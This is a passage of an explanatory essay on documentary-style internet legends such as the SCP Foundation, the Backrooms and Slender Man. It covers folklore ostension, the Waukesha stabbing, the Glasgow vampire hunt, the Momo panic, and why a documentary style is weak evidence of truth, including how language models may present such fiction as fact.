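# How language models handle internet legends presented as documents

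## Internet legends told as documents

A documentary-style legend is a story told as a record, such as a case file, found videotape, witness statement or wiki entry, that leaves open whether it is true. Two of the best known are the SCP Foundation, a huge collection of mock scientific files about paranormal objects, and the Backrooms, about an endless maze of empty yellow rooms. Both began as anonymous posts on the same internet forum. Most readers treat them as horror fiction and enjoy the pretence. Companies train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on web text that includes such stories, and the models sometimes present them as fact.

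The SCP Wiki's *SCP-426*, a file about a toaster, is a short example. It has an item number, an object class ("Euclid") and a set of "Special Containment Procedures", which keep the toaster in a windowless chamber and rotate its guards every month. The toaster toasts bread normally, but anyone who mentions it does so in the first person without noticing, which is why the file begins "I am to be sealed in a chamber". People who spend more than two months near it come to believe that they are toasters. The file also includes a case history of a family who received the toaster as a wedding gift. Three of them died, and black bars cover their surname. Four experiment logs follow, including one with a null result, in which a man in the next cell showed no effects.

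Suppose someone unfamiliar with the website receives only the text, in an email. Hardly any adult would believe in the toaster, and the last log ends on a joke, but no sentence in the entry identifies it as fiction. The reader would have to guess whether it was a comic story, a prop from a game, a prank, or the work of someone who is unwell. On the website, the entry has a score from readers' votes at the top and a Creative Commons licence at the bottom, and no secret agency would put either on a classified file. Without those two lines, and with a duller object than a possessed toaster, the reader would have much less evidence that the entry was fiction.

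### Who is supposed to believe what

Several older words cover neighbouring ground. They are easiest to keep apart by asking whom the maker or teller wants to believe the story.

A legend is a story that people pass on as something that happened, or might have happened, in the real world. Not everyone who tells it has to believe it, but the question of whether it is true has to come up. People argue about whether a house is haunted, but not about whether Cinderella had a coach. A rumour is usually a single unverified claim about current events, with little or no plot, and most people who spread it think it may be true. For example, a rumour spread that the makers of *The Poolrooms*, a horror film planned for release in December 2026, had used generative AI for parts of it. The directors responded with a statement about traditional filmmaking but did not flatly deny the claim.

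A hoaxer knows the hoax is false and wants people to believe it. Satire also contains falsehoods, but satirists want readers to see through them and recognise the real target.

Creepypasta is the internet's name for horror stories and images that users copy from site to site (the word plays on "copy and paste"). In *Secured, Contained, Protected*, a scholarly essay on the SCP Foundation, Dande (2021) describes anonymity as the rule in the genre. The writer of a story expects the regulars of a horror forum to pretend it is true, but a person who finds a copy elsewhere, without an author's name or the forum around it, may not know it is fiction. Slender Man, a faceless figure from a 2009 forum thread, spread in this way. The designers of an alternate reality game scatter a story across working websites, phone lines and posters, and players investigate it as if it were real. Someone who stumbles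 on one of the websites may likewise not realize, as the players do, that it is part of a game.

All of these words describe what somebody intends, so a text can change category without changing a word. If a user reposts a creepypasta as a true account to fool people, that repost is a hoax. With older material, the original intention may be impossible to determine. The legend of the arcade machine Polybius, for example, may have started as a hoax. An informed reader differs from an uninformed one mostly in having the frame, meaning the cues that show how to take a text, such as the forum it appeared on, its byline or its shelf in the bookshop. Cues like these are lost when the text is copied elsewhere.

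### The Backrooms, claim by claim

A legend usually contains claims that differ in reality status (whether something is true, false, invented as fiction, or unsettled). The common question of whether a legend is real therefore has to be answered separately for each claim.

The Backrooms began on /x/, the paranormal board of the imageboard 4chan. On 12 May 2019 an anonymous user asked others to post unsettling pictures and supplied one of an empty, carpeted room with yellow wallpaper and fluorescent lights. In a reply dated 13 May, someone named the place and wrote that anyone who "noclips" (a video-game term for passing through solid walls) out of reality ends up in roughly six hundred million square miles of such rooms, possibly with something else wandering nearby. Within days, writers on Reddit were adding further "levels" and hostile "entities", and no one had the authority to say which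 additions counted.

On 7 January 2022 Kane Parsons, then 16, uploaded a short film that he had made with animation and effects software and presented as a videotape from the 1990s. It grew into a series with its own plot, in which, in the 1980s, a research institute called Async opens a portal to the rooms. Parsons then directed a feature film for the studio A24. It was first screened on 7 May 2026 and opened in the United States on 29 May.

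The photograph is almost seventeen years older than the legend, and whoever took it had nothing to do with the story. For five years, few of the people who shared it knew where it came from. In May 2024, members of a Discord group traced it to an archived page of the renovation blog of a HobbyTown model shop in Oshkosh, Wisconsin. The shop was converting the upper floor of a former furniture store. The picture dates from 12 June 2002, and the blog entry of 2 March 2003 captioned it as a view of the "East (Oval) room", noted the lack of windows and described extensive water damage. (Accounts differ on whether the shop took over the building in 2002 or 2003; the date of the picture suggests the earlier year.)

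| Claim | Reality status | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The room in the photograph existed | True | The shop's archived blog |
| Visitors to Oshkosh can still see the yellow room | False | The shop turned it into a track for radio-controlled cars |
| People can fall out of reality into endless rooms | Invented as fiction | The premise first appears in the reply of May 2019 |
| Async opened a portal in the 1980s | Invented as fiction | Parsons added it for the video series |
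| A particular named person wrote the 2019 reply | Unsettled without further evidence | The post is anonymous |

The answer "the Backrooms are fake" is right about the endless rooms but misleading about the photograph, which is real. "The Backrooms are a real place in Wisconsin" is a worse answer, although the photograph was taken there. The claim about Async is true only within the fiction of Parsons's series, which is separate from the lore that other fans had built up.

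What is known about a legend can also change. Before May 2024, a careful writer would have reported that nobody had publicly identified the room. That statement is now wrong, but old web pages still contain it.

### How the SCP Foundation works

The SCP Foundation also started on /x/. On 22 June 2007 an anonymous user, later identified as Wesley Williams, posted a file on SCP-173, a concrete statue that cannot move while someone is watching it and breaks people's necks when they look away. Dande also dates the post to 2007, but the SCP Wiki's guide for new authors, *How to Write an SCP*, probably mistakenly gives 2008, the year fans set up the wiki. The photograph in the file also showed something real, a sculpture by the Japanese artist Izumi Katō, which Williams had used without permission. The wiki's staff removed the photograph in 2022.

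Largely because the number 173 implied at least 172 other objects and an organisation to look after them, other users began to write the missing files. By July 2026 the wiki had entries for more than 10,400 objects and more than 6,300 prose stories, along with branches in 15 other languages. Writers apply for membership, and first-time authors who want feedback on a draft must first have two experienced reviewers approve the idea. Members vote on entries once they are posted, and unpopular ones are removed. SCP Wiki's *Guide For Reading* warns newcomers that there is no central storyline and gives the extreme case of SCP-001, for which any author may propose a version and many have.

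Almost every file follows one template: item number, object class, containment procedures, description, and optional addenda such as interviews or test logs. The class records how hard an object is to contain, not how dangerous it is. The SCP Wiki guide defines a file as a short story in the style of a secret government document, and says authors should put the ordinary facts first. For a monstrous bear, they should give the species, the weight of 450 kilograms and the standing height of 2.8 metres before mentioning that it has six paws. The guide also says containment measures should be within the reach of current technology, because readers will find them more plausible.

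Dande attributes the files' air of authority to their terse, empirical language and lack of moral comment. The procedures use the form "is to be", which leaves no room for argument, and arbitrary deletions of names and dates suggest a fuller record somewhere else. Dande also notes that in the stories the Foundation hides what it finds. If a giant worm burst through a city street, its agents would cart the worm off, delete the recordings, fake a chemical leak to explain the damage and give the witnesses drugs that erase memory. If the story were true, then, readers would never have heard of the worm. Real conspiracy theories often have the same structure, which can make the lack of outside evidence, normally a good reason for doubt, look like confirmation to someone already inclined to believe.

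The site does contain a disclaimer, an explicit statement that its contents are fictional, but a reader has to go to the right page for it. SCP Wiki's *About the SCP Foundation* opens in character, with a message from "The Administrator" and a mission statement that welcomes the reader as a recruit. Below that, under the heading "About Us", it describes the site as a "collaborative speculative fiction website", though the sentence ends with a playful "or so it may appear". The guides for readers and authors are just as open, and SCP Wiki's *Guide for Writing* calls the files "fictional documents". The front page is less direct. It warns visitors that the database is classified and that intruders face detention, so they have to infer that the site is fiction from the writing competitions and licensing notes further down.

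The disclaimer is enough for readers who arrive through the home page, but entries also circulate on their own. *SCP-173*, a page on the free web host Google Sites, reproduces the description of the statue and the instructions for entering its container. *SCP Wiki Dataset*, on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, stores entries in a table with one column for a short description, one for the text of the file, and none for genre. The dataset shows how easily an entry can be separated from its disclaimer, though its existence is not evidence that any company has trained a model on it.

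### What a language model does with such a text

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining they run a neural network over an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the network's internal numbers, its parameters, so that it predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. In symbols, training reduces the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

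where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p$ is the probability that the model gave it. Nothing in the formula stands for truth. A model that expects "Object Class" after an SCP item number gets a lower loss, and so does one that expects "Paris" after "the capital of France is". Information about genre can still help, since a text's being fiction affects what is likely to come next.

Finetuning is further training on a smaller, chosen body of text or on ratings of the model's answers, and developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant. In retrieval, software around the model searches the web when a question arrives and adds passages from the pages it finds to the model's input. The model then composes an answer from those passages, without any further training. An error from training stays in the model's parameters until someone changes them, while an error from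 a retrieved page might have been avoided if the search had found a different page.

A model can repeat, describe or assert a claim from a legend. It repeats the claim when a user asks for the opening of the toaster file and gets it word for word. It describes the claim when it writes "in this story, a toaster makes people speak of it as 'I'", and asserts it when it writes "there is a toaster that makes people speak of it as 'I'". Only the assertion is a mistake about the world. The difference between describing and asserting is often just a few words such as "in this story", which fans routinely leave out when they talk to one another. That is harmless when both people know the story is fiction, but a model usually cannot tell whether the person asking is a fan or a worried twelve-year-old.

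The question of whether language models "fall for" internet legends combines three questions, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

- Does the model know that the legend is invented? "Know" is shorthand here for a steady tendency to give the right answer to a direct question, such as "Is SCP-173 fictional?", however the user words it. It implies nothing about consciousness.
- Does it use that knowledge? A test would leave the subject of fiction out. A user might ask for help with a safety plan for a warehouse that contains an SCP-173, and the tester would check whether the plan treats the statue as a physical hazard.
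- Does it say so? Asked simply "What is SCP-173?", the model may give an accurate summary of the file and never mention that someone made it up.

If a model doesn't know that a legend is fiction, its developers have to supply that knowledge, either through training or by giving the model better pages when the question is asked. If the model has the knowledge but leaves it out, the fault lies in how it answers, and more facts about the SCP Foundation may not help. It is often impossible to tell which has happened from one bad answer. In *Google's AI Overviews Feature Is Telling Users That SCP Horror Fiction Entities Are Real*, Dupré found that at least 20 of Google's AI-written search summaries presented SCP entries as fact, but the summaries alone cannot settle whether the underlying model would have called the same entries fiction if asked directly.

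## Ostension: how people act out a legend

Folklorists call the acting out of a legend ostension, from the Latin for "showing". In 1954 hundreds of Glasgow children went to a cemetery to hunt a vampire, and in 2014 two girls in Wisconsin stabbed a friend because of a character from an internet forum. A correction has to be longer when people have acted on the story, whereas someone who reads in a search summary that SCP-173 is real only needs to be told that a forum user made it up.

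Linda Dégh and Andrew Vázsonyi brought the term "ostension" into folklore studies in a 1983 paper, *Does the Word "Dog" Bite?* The word "dog" cannot bite, but they argued that a story about a murder can do harm because someone may carry it out. Everyone accepts that facts turn into stories, they argued, but stories also turn into facts when people act them out, and the deed then passes the legend on just as telling it would.

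Tolbert and Gramigna (2024), in *Res Ipsa*, explain the argument about ostension with one of its original examples, poisoned Halloween candy. The story that strangers poison children's sweets is widespread, although documented cases are few. A killer who knows the story commits a murder that resembles it, and newspaper reports of the murder strengthen the legend. On this view, the neighbour who repeats the story, the journalist who prints it and the killer who acts it out are all telling the same legend by different means.

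The best-known real case fits the legend only loosely. On Halloween night in 1974, Ronald O'Bryan, a Texas optician, gave his eight-year-old son a sweet laced with cyanide, having recently insured the boy's life. He then blamed a stranger, which the legend made more believable. So a child has died from poisoned Halloween candy, but the case is not evidence for the legend, in which strangers poison candy at random.

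Dégh and Vázsonyi separated this kind of showing from theatre because a copycat murderer, unlike an actor playing one, really kills someone. The folklorist Bill Ellis later defined it more broadly as "the patterning of real-life actions on a shared narrative model", which doesn't require the person to believe the story or anyone to be hurt. Ellis had earlier studied how rumours of satanic cults influenced real murder investigations, and called legends "maps for action", which police officers can follow as well as criminals. *Participatory Memetic Violence* (Ondrak, 2025) takes up the phrase.

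### Pranks, mistakes and night-time visits

Dégh and Vázsonyi distinguished the varieties of ostension by imagining a visit to a house said to be haunted. If a real ghost appeared, that would be ostension proper, because the ghost would show that it existed by appearing. Among human deeds, the O'Bryan murder is about as close to ostension proper as a real case comes.

In pseudo-ostension, a hoaxer stages the legend, for instance by putting on a sheet and frightening visitors. The most famous photograph of the Loch Ness monster is an example. The *Daily Mail* printed it in 1934, and some sixty years later researchers published a confession that it showed a toy submarine with a model head and neck. Examining the print for retouching would not have exposed the hoax, because it was a real photograph of a real object in the water.

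Quasi-ostension involves no trick. Someone sincerely takes an ambiguous event for the thing in the legend, as when a visitor hears a floorboard and concludes that the ghost is upstairs. Kitta (2015), in *What Happens When the Pictures Are No Longer Photoshops?*, quotes a person who had been reading Slender Man stories and then, walking home late, felt watched. The walker knew the idea was "stupid" and that the stories had put it there, and still kept thinking that it might be him. Kitta also found the order reversed: some people had the eerie experience first and attributed it to Slender Man afterwards. To call such people liars would be a mistake, because the feeling was real and only the explanation was wrong. (Dégh and Vázsonyi had a separate term, false ostension, for a lie about an encounter that never took place, and another, proto-ostension, for a teller who turns someone else's story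 into a first-person one.)

A legend trip is a visit to a place because of the story attached to it, usually to test the story. Utah State Magazine's *Confronting Slender Man* describes one that folklorists in Utah make every year. They join hands around a statue called the Weeping Woman and walk in a circle, chanting "Weep, woman, weep" thirteen times. Few of them can expect the statue to weep. For most people, especially the young, a trip like this is about friendship and courage. But it needs a story about the place, and visitors who have an odd experience there can add it to the story.

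### How Slender Man acquired a past

Slender Man is unusual because the forum posts that created him survive, with dates. On 10 June 2009 Eric Knudsen, using the name Victor Surge, posted two doctored photographs in a thread for fake paranormal pictures on the comedy website Something Awful. They showed children with a tall, faceless figure in the background. One caption dated its photograph to 1986 and named a photographer who had been missing since that June. It said that fourteen children had vanished, that a library had burned a week later, and that officials had attributed the figure to film defects and confiscated the original. Like the black bars in an SCP file, these details suggest a fuller record that the reader cannot see.

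Everybody in the thread knew that Slender Man was made up. Tolbert (2013), in *The Sort of Story That Has You Covering Your Mirrors*, quotes a user who found him interesting partly because he was fake and "we know, for a fact" that he came from the thread. Over the next eight months, users added photographs, recordings and stories that did not always agree. In some he had tentacles, in some he took out his victims' organs, bagged them and put them back, and in others he impaled people on trees. The folklorist Trevor Blank told SUNY Potsdam, where he teaches, that people had an image and a rough backstory about kidnapped children, and made hundreds of different stories from them.

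Ten days after the first pictures of Slender Man appeared, three film-makers uploaded the first episode of *Marble Hornets*, a YouTube series presented as tapes from an abandoned student film. By the time Tolbert wrote, the series had reached 71 episodes, the first episode had more than 2.7 million views, and a video game let players try to escape from Slender Man in the dark.

Tolbert calls what the forum did reverse ostension. Normally, people act on a legend that already exists. The forum's users had no legend, so they made the traces one would have left, such as snapshots, witness accounts and antique woodcuts, and assembled a tradition out of them. One user posted a folk tale and said it came from *Ghost Stories from the American South*, a real 1985 book by the folklorist W. K. McNeil that contains no such tale. The post also included an analysis in McNeil's name.

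Another user had a longer plan. Members had written a Wikipedia article about Slender Man within about a week, and Wikipedia's editors had quickly deleted it as vandalism. The user thought members should have built up other websites first and only then added a short, sceptical article with words such as "alleged", but the deletion had ruled that out. The user instead proposed a rambling conspiracy website, which could label some of the pictures as obvious forgeries and others as impossible to discount. The user predicted that if members kept it low-key for a year or more, the story would creep into internet culture and might even attract "lazy reporters who don't fact-check stuff". Tolbert interprets the aim as getting people to believe that other people believed in Slender Man.

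This involves two claims, that the creature exists and that people have told stories about it for centuries. Dégh and Vázsonyi had already noticed the difference when they called Dracula a "fictitious legend", because the public takes for granted a rich body of Dracula folklore that, in their view, does not exist. An answer that says "Slender Man isn't real, he's just a figure from old German folklore" correctly rejects the first claim but wrongly accepts the second. Cautious wording doesn't prevent this mistake, since a sentence that casts doubt on a medieval legend still implies that the legend is medieval.

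Knudsen did not expect the character to leave the forum. In an interview that Tolbert cites, he reasoned that an urban legend needs an audience ignorant of its origin, and anyone could look up the thread. The pictures spread anyway. Lynne McNeill, a folklorist at Utah State University, gave the likely explanation in Utah State Magazine: the images were obviously fictional where they first appeared, but lost that context as people passed them around. At a party shortly after the 2014 stabbing, Kitta saw a boy pull his T-shirt over his head and chase the other children as Slender Man. The children said that none of them had read about him online or seen him on television, and that everyone just knew about him. A six-year-old said he was like the Boogeyman and lived in the woods, but could also be under your bed.

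### The stabbing in Waukesha

On 31 May 2014 Morgan Geyser and Anissa Weier, both 12, took a friend into the woods in Waukesha, Wisconsin, and stabbed her 19 times. A cyclist found her, and she survived. One wound had missed a major artery near her heart by a millimetre, according to Overland's *In defence of Slender Man* (2014). The girls had been planning the attack since December. They told police that they wanted to prove Slender Man was real and to become his "proxies", the fans' word for his human servants. Afterwards they meant to walk to the mansion in a northern Wisconsin forest where they believed he lived.

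The girls therefore took their stated motive, the role they wanted and their destination from the lore, but this doesn't show that the story alone would have led them to violence. *The Eleven-Year History of the Media-Fiction Effects that Underpin Participatory Nihilistic Violence* reports that Geyser had early-onset childhood schizophrenia. The courts found both girls not guilty because of mental disease or defect. Millions of people had watched or read the same material by then, but reporters have linked only a handful of violent acts to it.

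The local police chief warned parents that the internet was full of "dark and wicked things". Snopes, the fact-checking site, answered that the Slender Man stories were no more wicked than a Stephen King novel. Tolbert's *Dark and Wicked Things* argued that news outlets could use the character to stir up a moral panic and that folklorists were in a good position to resist it. Andrew Peck, then a doctoral candidate who had followed Slender Man from the beginning, told *The Washington Post* that "the character was invented to be fake" and compared it to a campfire story. The University of Wisconsin's *"Slender Man" recedes in Wisconsin stabbing case* reproduces the remark.

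Peck was right about the people who made the character and about most of their audience. But the description leaves out the two girls, who seem to have come across the campfire story without the setting that marks it as make-believe. Blank and McNeill allowed for readers like them in *Slender Man is Coming* (2018), a collection of essays they edited, where they call Slender Man "an intentionally created legend" with the right features to be believable. In the same book, Peck proposes that folklorists talk of ostensive practice instead of ostensive action, which moves attention from one shocking deed to the many things people habitually do with a story. Mikel Koven, another contributor, doubts that Slender Man is a legend at all. He thinks it resembles legends in style but lacks the belief behind real ones. His doubt is fair for the forum of 2009 but much harder to maintain for Waukesha.

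The court case also keeps changing, so an answer about where Geyser is now can go out of date in a week, unlike an answer about who invented Slender Man. ABC News' *'Just Google' me* reports that Geyser moved from a psychiatric hospital to a group home in 2025 and left it two months later, after cutting off a monitoring bracelet. Police arrested her in Illinois and she went back to hospital. Charniak (2026), in *Slender Man stabber Morgan Geyser seeks conditional release after escape*, described a new request for release that September. Her attorney had withdrawn it by 1 December, according to TMJ4 News' *Morgan Geyser's attorney withdraws petition for conditional release* (2026).

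Ondrak applies the same ideas to a worse kind of copying, in which young attackers imitate earlier ones whom an online following has turned into folk heroes. In November 2025 a 17-year-old set off bombs at a school in Jakarta while carrying replica guns covered in references to previous attacks. The replicas could not fire, so Ondrak reads them as props in a performance. Investigators were still looking into the motive when he wrote, and his reading may turn out to be too neat. The parallel is also limited because the crimes in this "legend" really happened, so no one could tell a follower that the story was made up.

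### The vampire with iron teeth

Adults blamed a new medium for children's behaviour sixty years before Waukesha. On the evening of 23 September 1954, hundreds of children gathered at the Southern Necropolis, a cemetery in the Gorbals district of Glasgow. Some were as young as four, and some carried knives or sharpened sticks. They told a police constable that they were looking for a seven-foot vampire with iron teeth who had killed and eaten two boys, although no boys were missing. A headmaster told the children to go home, and rain helped to disperse them, but they came back on the next two nights.

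Newspapers and campaigners blamed American horror comics. An existing campaign against the comics used the hunt as evidence, and in 1955 Parliament passed a law against selling such comics to children. The folklorists Sandy Hobbs and David Cornwell re-examined the case in the 1980s and were not persuaded. They knew of no comic with a vampire of this description, but a beast with iron teeth appears in the Book of Daniel, and another monster appears in "Jenny wi' the Airn Teeth", a nineteenth-century Scottish poem about a creature who comes for children who won't sleep. Hobbs and Cornwell also collected accounts of other hunts by Glasgow children, some from the 1930s, before the comics could have had any influence.

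The American comic *Dark Mysteries* did print a story called "The Vampire with the Iron Teeth", dated December 1953, though people retelling the legend still repeat the false claim that no such comic existed. Nobody has shown that a copy reached the Gorbals, however, and a comic from 1953 cannot explain hunts in the 1930s. Most likely, Glasgow children already had a habit of hunting monsters, and this monster's teeth could have come from any of several sources.

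The vampire hunt is well documented, but the vampire and the two dead boys were not real, and the role of comics is unsettled. A reply that dismissed the whole story as an urban myth would be wrong about the hunt, which several hundred people saw.

### Momo and Blue Whale: a panic without the deeds

People undoubtedly acted in the Waukesha and Glasgow cases. Ostension is harder to apply when the acts themselves are known only from hearsay.

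The Momo challenge was supposedly a game in which a face with bulging eyes appeared in messages or in the middle of children's videos and ordered children to hurt themselves. The face came from a sculpture by the Japanese artist Keisuke Aiso, which a Tokyo gallery had exhibited in 2016. In February 2019, warnings from parents, schools and some police forces spread rapidly across Britain. YouTube said it had seen no evidence of videos promoting the challenge, and the charities Samaritans and NSPCC knew of no confirmed case of a child being harmed by it.

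The Blue Whale story is less clear. In 2016 the Russian newspaper *Novaya Gazeta* linked about 130 teenage suicides to groups on the social network VKontakte, and the version that spread abroad described a game of fifty tasks in fifty days, ending in suicide. Reporters who followed up the deaths could not establish that a game had caused them. India's government investigated suspected cases there and announced in 2018 that it could not establish the game's involvement in any of them. However, a Russian court did jail a man in 2017 for inciting teenagers to suicide through such groups. It is therefore too simple to call Blue Whale a hoax, though there has never been enough evidence that it killed 130 teenagers.

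If ostension means performing the deed in a legend, there was hardly any in the Momo case. There was plenty under Ellis's broader definition, because a head teacher who sends home a warning letter or a parent who takes away a phone is also acting on a shared story. These actions did happen, and they frightened children who might otherwise never have seen the face. But because the definition is broad enough to include them, we learn almost nothing about whether any child obeyed the messages by calling Momo a case of ostension.

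The concept can also make people too quick to believe a report. Someone who has learned from Waukesha that legends come true may accept a thin report of a Momo injury because it fits the theory. Young people harm themselves for many reasons, and a relative or police officer who has heard of the challenge may wrongly blame it for a death, which would be quasi-ostension by the investigators. A prankster who sends a classmate the Momo face has committed pseudo-ostension by sending a real message about a game that does not exist. It makes sense to confirm from a court record, a hospital or a named witness that an act took place before asking whether the person was following a story.

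### The objection from semiotics

Tolbert and Gramigna think folklorists have been using the wrong word. In semiotics, the study of signs, ostension means communicating by presenting the thing itself. In Umberto Eco's example, someone who wants cigarettes but does not speak the language holds up a packet. Ivo Osolsobě, the Czech theorist who influenced Dégh and Vázsonyi most, held that people cannot lie by ostension in this sense, because it can only present what is there, and he excluded false fronts from it.

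A copycat murder does not present the original murder in this way. It is a second murder that resembles the first, which remains in the past or, with a fictional monster, never happened. Tolbert and Gramigna conclude that re-enactment has no direct connection with semiotic ostension. They prefer the folklorist John McDowell's term "virtual ostension" for the feeling a skilled storyteller can create that absent events are happening in front of the audience. Legend trips combine semiotic and virtual ostension, since the guide who says "here's the tree where they met" is pointing at an actual tree. Tolbert and Gramigna also ask who is entitled to rule that a ghost was not real, since someone must do so to distinguish ostension proper from quasi-ostension. They also call Tolbert's own earlier term, "reverse ostension", awkward.

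This is a convincing objection to the vocabulary, but it doesn't affect Dégh and Vázsonyi's main observation that people pattern their actions on stories. The worry about who may judge whether a ghost is real matters less for the legends here, because Slender Man's first appearance has a known date and author. The semiotic point is also useful in practice, because if a re-enactment never presents the original, it is evidence only that the re-enactment happened. The stabbing in Waukesha, for example, made Slender Man no more real than he was before Knudsen posted the pictures on 10 June 2009.

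Until 31 May 2014, "it is only a story" was a complete reply to a parent who asked whether Slender Man was dangerous. Now the parent needs to know that someone invented him, and also that two children who believed in him stabbed their 12-year-old friend 19 times and nearly killed her.

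## What a documentary style proves

The captions on the first Slender Man pictures mentioned a year, a missing photographer and a library fire. People who saw the pictures outside the forum where they were first posted had little else to judge them by. Such details make a story more convincing, but they are weak evidence that it is true, because a writer can invent them as easily as a witness can remember them.

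### How tellers make a legend believable

In 2008 the folklorist Elliott Oring described a "rhetoric of truth", the techniques legend tellers use to persuade listeners to take their stories seriously. Burger and Anemaet summarise Oring's account in *Exploring Everyday Ethos* (2011) and apply it to arguments on internet forums. Oring took the framework from Aristotle, who held that speakers persuade through argument, emotion and ethos, which is the impression they give of their own character. A ghost story depends heavily on ethos because the listener was not there and has only the teller to rely on.

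A story is more believable when its source has some standing, and even more so when the source has something to lose. A physician who tells a ghost story risks a reputation as a scientist, so listeners suppose something must really have happened. Good storytellers also seem to have sound judgment. They say they never used to believe in ghosts, concede that they sound crazy, and admit what they don't know. Some describe a test, such as waving their arms to make sure the figure wasn't their own reflection.

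Oring calls the gap between the teller and the supposed source distancing. A story is most believable when it happened to the teller, less so when it happened to a named friend, and least of all when it has no source. A "friend of a friend" is a useful compromise because the source sounds traceable but the teller does not have to answer for holes in the story. Tellers can also choose the distance. One narrator told a ghost story about somebody else and, a month later, told it as a personal experience. Roald Dahl told dinner guests urban legends as if they had happened to him.

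In the older, Aristotelian tradition, speakers show that they know their subject by giving precise details and numbers. Narrators normally admit doubt in legends, even when they mean to convince. Lipatova (2020), in *It is not an improbable fiction, but true*, argues that signs of the narrator's hesitation always appear in the text alongside assurances that it is true.

Documentary-style legends have written and filmed equivalents.

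| Device in a spoken legend | Why it persuades | Equivalent online |
|---|---|---|
| Named witness or respected source | Somebody seems to answer for the story | A researcher's signature, an agency's name, a photo credit |
| Distancing | Nobody can blame the teller for gaps | An uploader who is only passing on someone else's tapes |
| Reluctant narrator | The teller had no wish to believe | A flat report by an official with no interest in ghosts |
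| Precise detail | It suggests that someone measured or wrote things down | Log numbers, timestamps, weights in kilograms |
| Admitted doubt or ignorance | It suggests caution | Redactions, missing pages, damaged footage |
| Reported test | It suggests that the teller tried to be wrong | An experiment log with a null result |

The match is inexact in places. A black bar over a name implies that somebody knows it, unlike a witness saying "I don't know." Damaged footage also has a practical use, since it hides flaws in the costume.

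Oring did not count how often people use these devices, and left out the sceptics. Burger and Anemaet tried to address both omissions by studying 25 Dutch forum discussions, from 2000 to 2008, about whether strangers drug people's drinks in bars. In 234 messages of more than 50 words, they found 217 uses of such devices, 173 by people who thought the threat was real and 44 by debunkers. First-hand stories were the most common device. The more detailed counts are unreliable, since in a pilot test the two coders agreed on believers' claims to expertise barely more often than chance would predict, but the overall difference between believers and debunkers is large. Burger and Anemaet suggest that believers carry the burden of proof and have to work harder to seem reliable.

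One of the believers was Bianca, a teenager who fell ill at a dance party in 2004. She told the forum exactly how much she had drunk, "five Vodka Red Bull cocktails", and said she was not one to jump to conclusions. Someone whose drink had been drugged would have good reason to write like this, and so would someone who had mistaken the effects of the vodka for a drug. The exact count and the claim of caution show that she wanted people to believe her, whether or not she had been drugged.

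Oring (1990), in *Legend Truth News*, argued that folklorists call a story a legend because they disbelieve it, and that without their disbelief legends would become news. This goes too far for Slender Man, because we know when he was invented. But it is a good reason not to expect a story's form to show whether it is true.

### From style to truth

People rarely state the argument from style in full. For a secret file, it would run roughly as follows.

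1. This text has item numbers, deletions and a flat official tone.
2. Genuine secret files have those features.
3. So this text is a genuine secret file.
4. What a genuine file reports is true.
5. So what this text reports is true.

The text shares those features with genuine files, but this doesn't prove that it is genuine, because forgers can copy them, just as they print serial numbers on fake banknotes. Genuine files can also contain false statements. If a Glasgow constable in 1954 had written down the children's statement that a vampire had eaten two boys, the notebook would have been a genuine police record of a false claim.

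A documentary style makes a file more likely to be genuine if the style is more common in genuine files than in imitations, but people who imitate secret files can find plenty of help. In SCP Wiki's *Clinical Tone*, a contributor teaches newcomers to drop contractions and slang, give sizes in figures, and describe a monster without sympathy. One example is a gigantic root-like creature, which its author gave a mass of more than 80,000 metric tons and "an unmeasurably high Vickers hardness" instead of calling it invincible. SCP Wiki's *Guide Hub* links to a page of test logs and warning notices that authors can copy and paste.

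Redactions take even less effort. Eskobar, a moderator who wrote an early guide to them, notes that most people paste their black bars from somewhere else. Eskobar accepts that redactions add realism, since real government documents have them, but is more interested in how they affect the imagination. The best deletions let readers fill in the details while steering them towards one frightening conclusion. A censor in a real agency removes parts of a complete text, but the text under a fictional redaction may never have existed. SCP-579 has no description section, and Eskobar guarantees that its author has no idea what most of the deletions cover.

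Imitators can also overdo the style. Writers on the SCP Wiki prefer "expire" to "die", which *Clinical Tone* lists among the site's quirks. Someone who reads medical or military records for a living might therefore recognise an imitation because it sounds more official than a real one.

### The same argument with numbers

Bayes's rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. Write $G$ for "the file is genuine", $I$ for "the file is an imitation" and $S$ for "the file has the documentary style". Then

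$$\frac{P(G \mid S)}{P(I \mid S)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(I)} \times \frac{P(S \mid G)}{P(S \mid I)}$$

The left side is the odds that the file is genuine after the reader has seen its style. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which are the odds before the reader saw the style. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how common the style is in genuine files divided by how common it is in imitations.

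Suppose that among files about paranormal objects on the internet, one is genuine for every 999 imitations. Suppose also that 90% of the genuine files have the documentary style and 60% of the imitations do. These numbers are illustrative, and one in a thousand is generous to the paranormal. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.60, or 1.5, so

$$\frac{1}{999} \times 1.5 = \frac{1.5}{999}$$

and the probability that the file is genuine is 1.5/1000.5, or about 0.15%. It was 0.1% before. In a collection of a million such files, 900 genuine ones and 599,400 imitations would have the style, so a reader who trusted it would be wrong more than 99.8% of the time.

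The likelihood ratio would have to be 999 for the file to be as likely genuine as not, which means that only about one imitation in 1,110 could have the style. The absence of the style would be more informative than its presence. On the same figures, 10% of genuine files and 40% of imitations lack the style, so a file without it has a likelihood ratio of one quarter, and the odds that it is genuine fall to about 1 to 4,000.

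Ten features with a ratio of 1.5 each would multiply the odds by about 58 and raise the probability to roughly 5.5%, but only if having one feature doesn't make the others more likely, both among genuine files and among imitations. A writer who copies a template gets the item number, the warning notice and the black bars all at once, so ten features may be little stronger evidence than one.

Nobody has measured the real percentages, and exposed hoaxes are a poor guide to them. DeCarlo (2023), in *Digital Hoax-Lore*, examines legends whose makers disguised them as authentic folklore. The examples include the covert marketing campaign for the 1999 film *The Blair Witch Project* and "Ever Dream This Man", a viral poster that DeCarlo treats as performance art. DeCarlo chose only cases that their creators had debunked. This is sensible in a study of hoaxes, but it leaves out imitations whose makers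 have kept quiet, which may include some of the most convincing ones.

### Evidence that does discriminate

A feature is good evidence that a document is genuine if a genuine record would probably have it and an imitation would probably lack it. Provenance, the history of where a document came from and who held it, is often good evidence.

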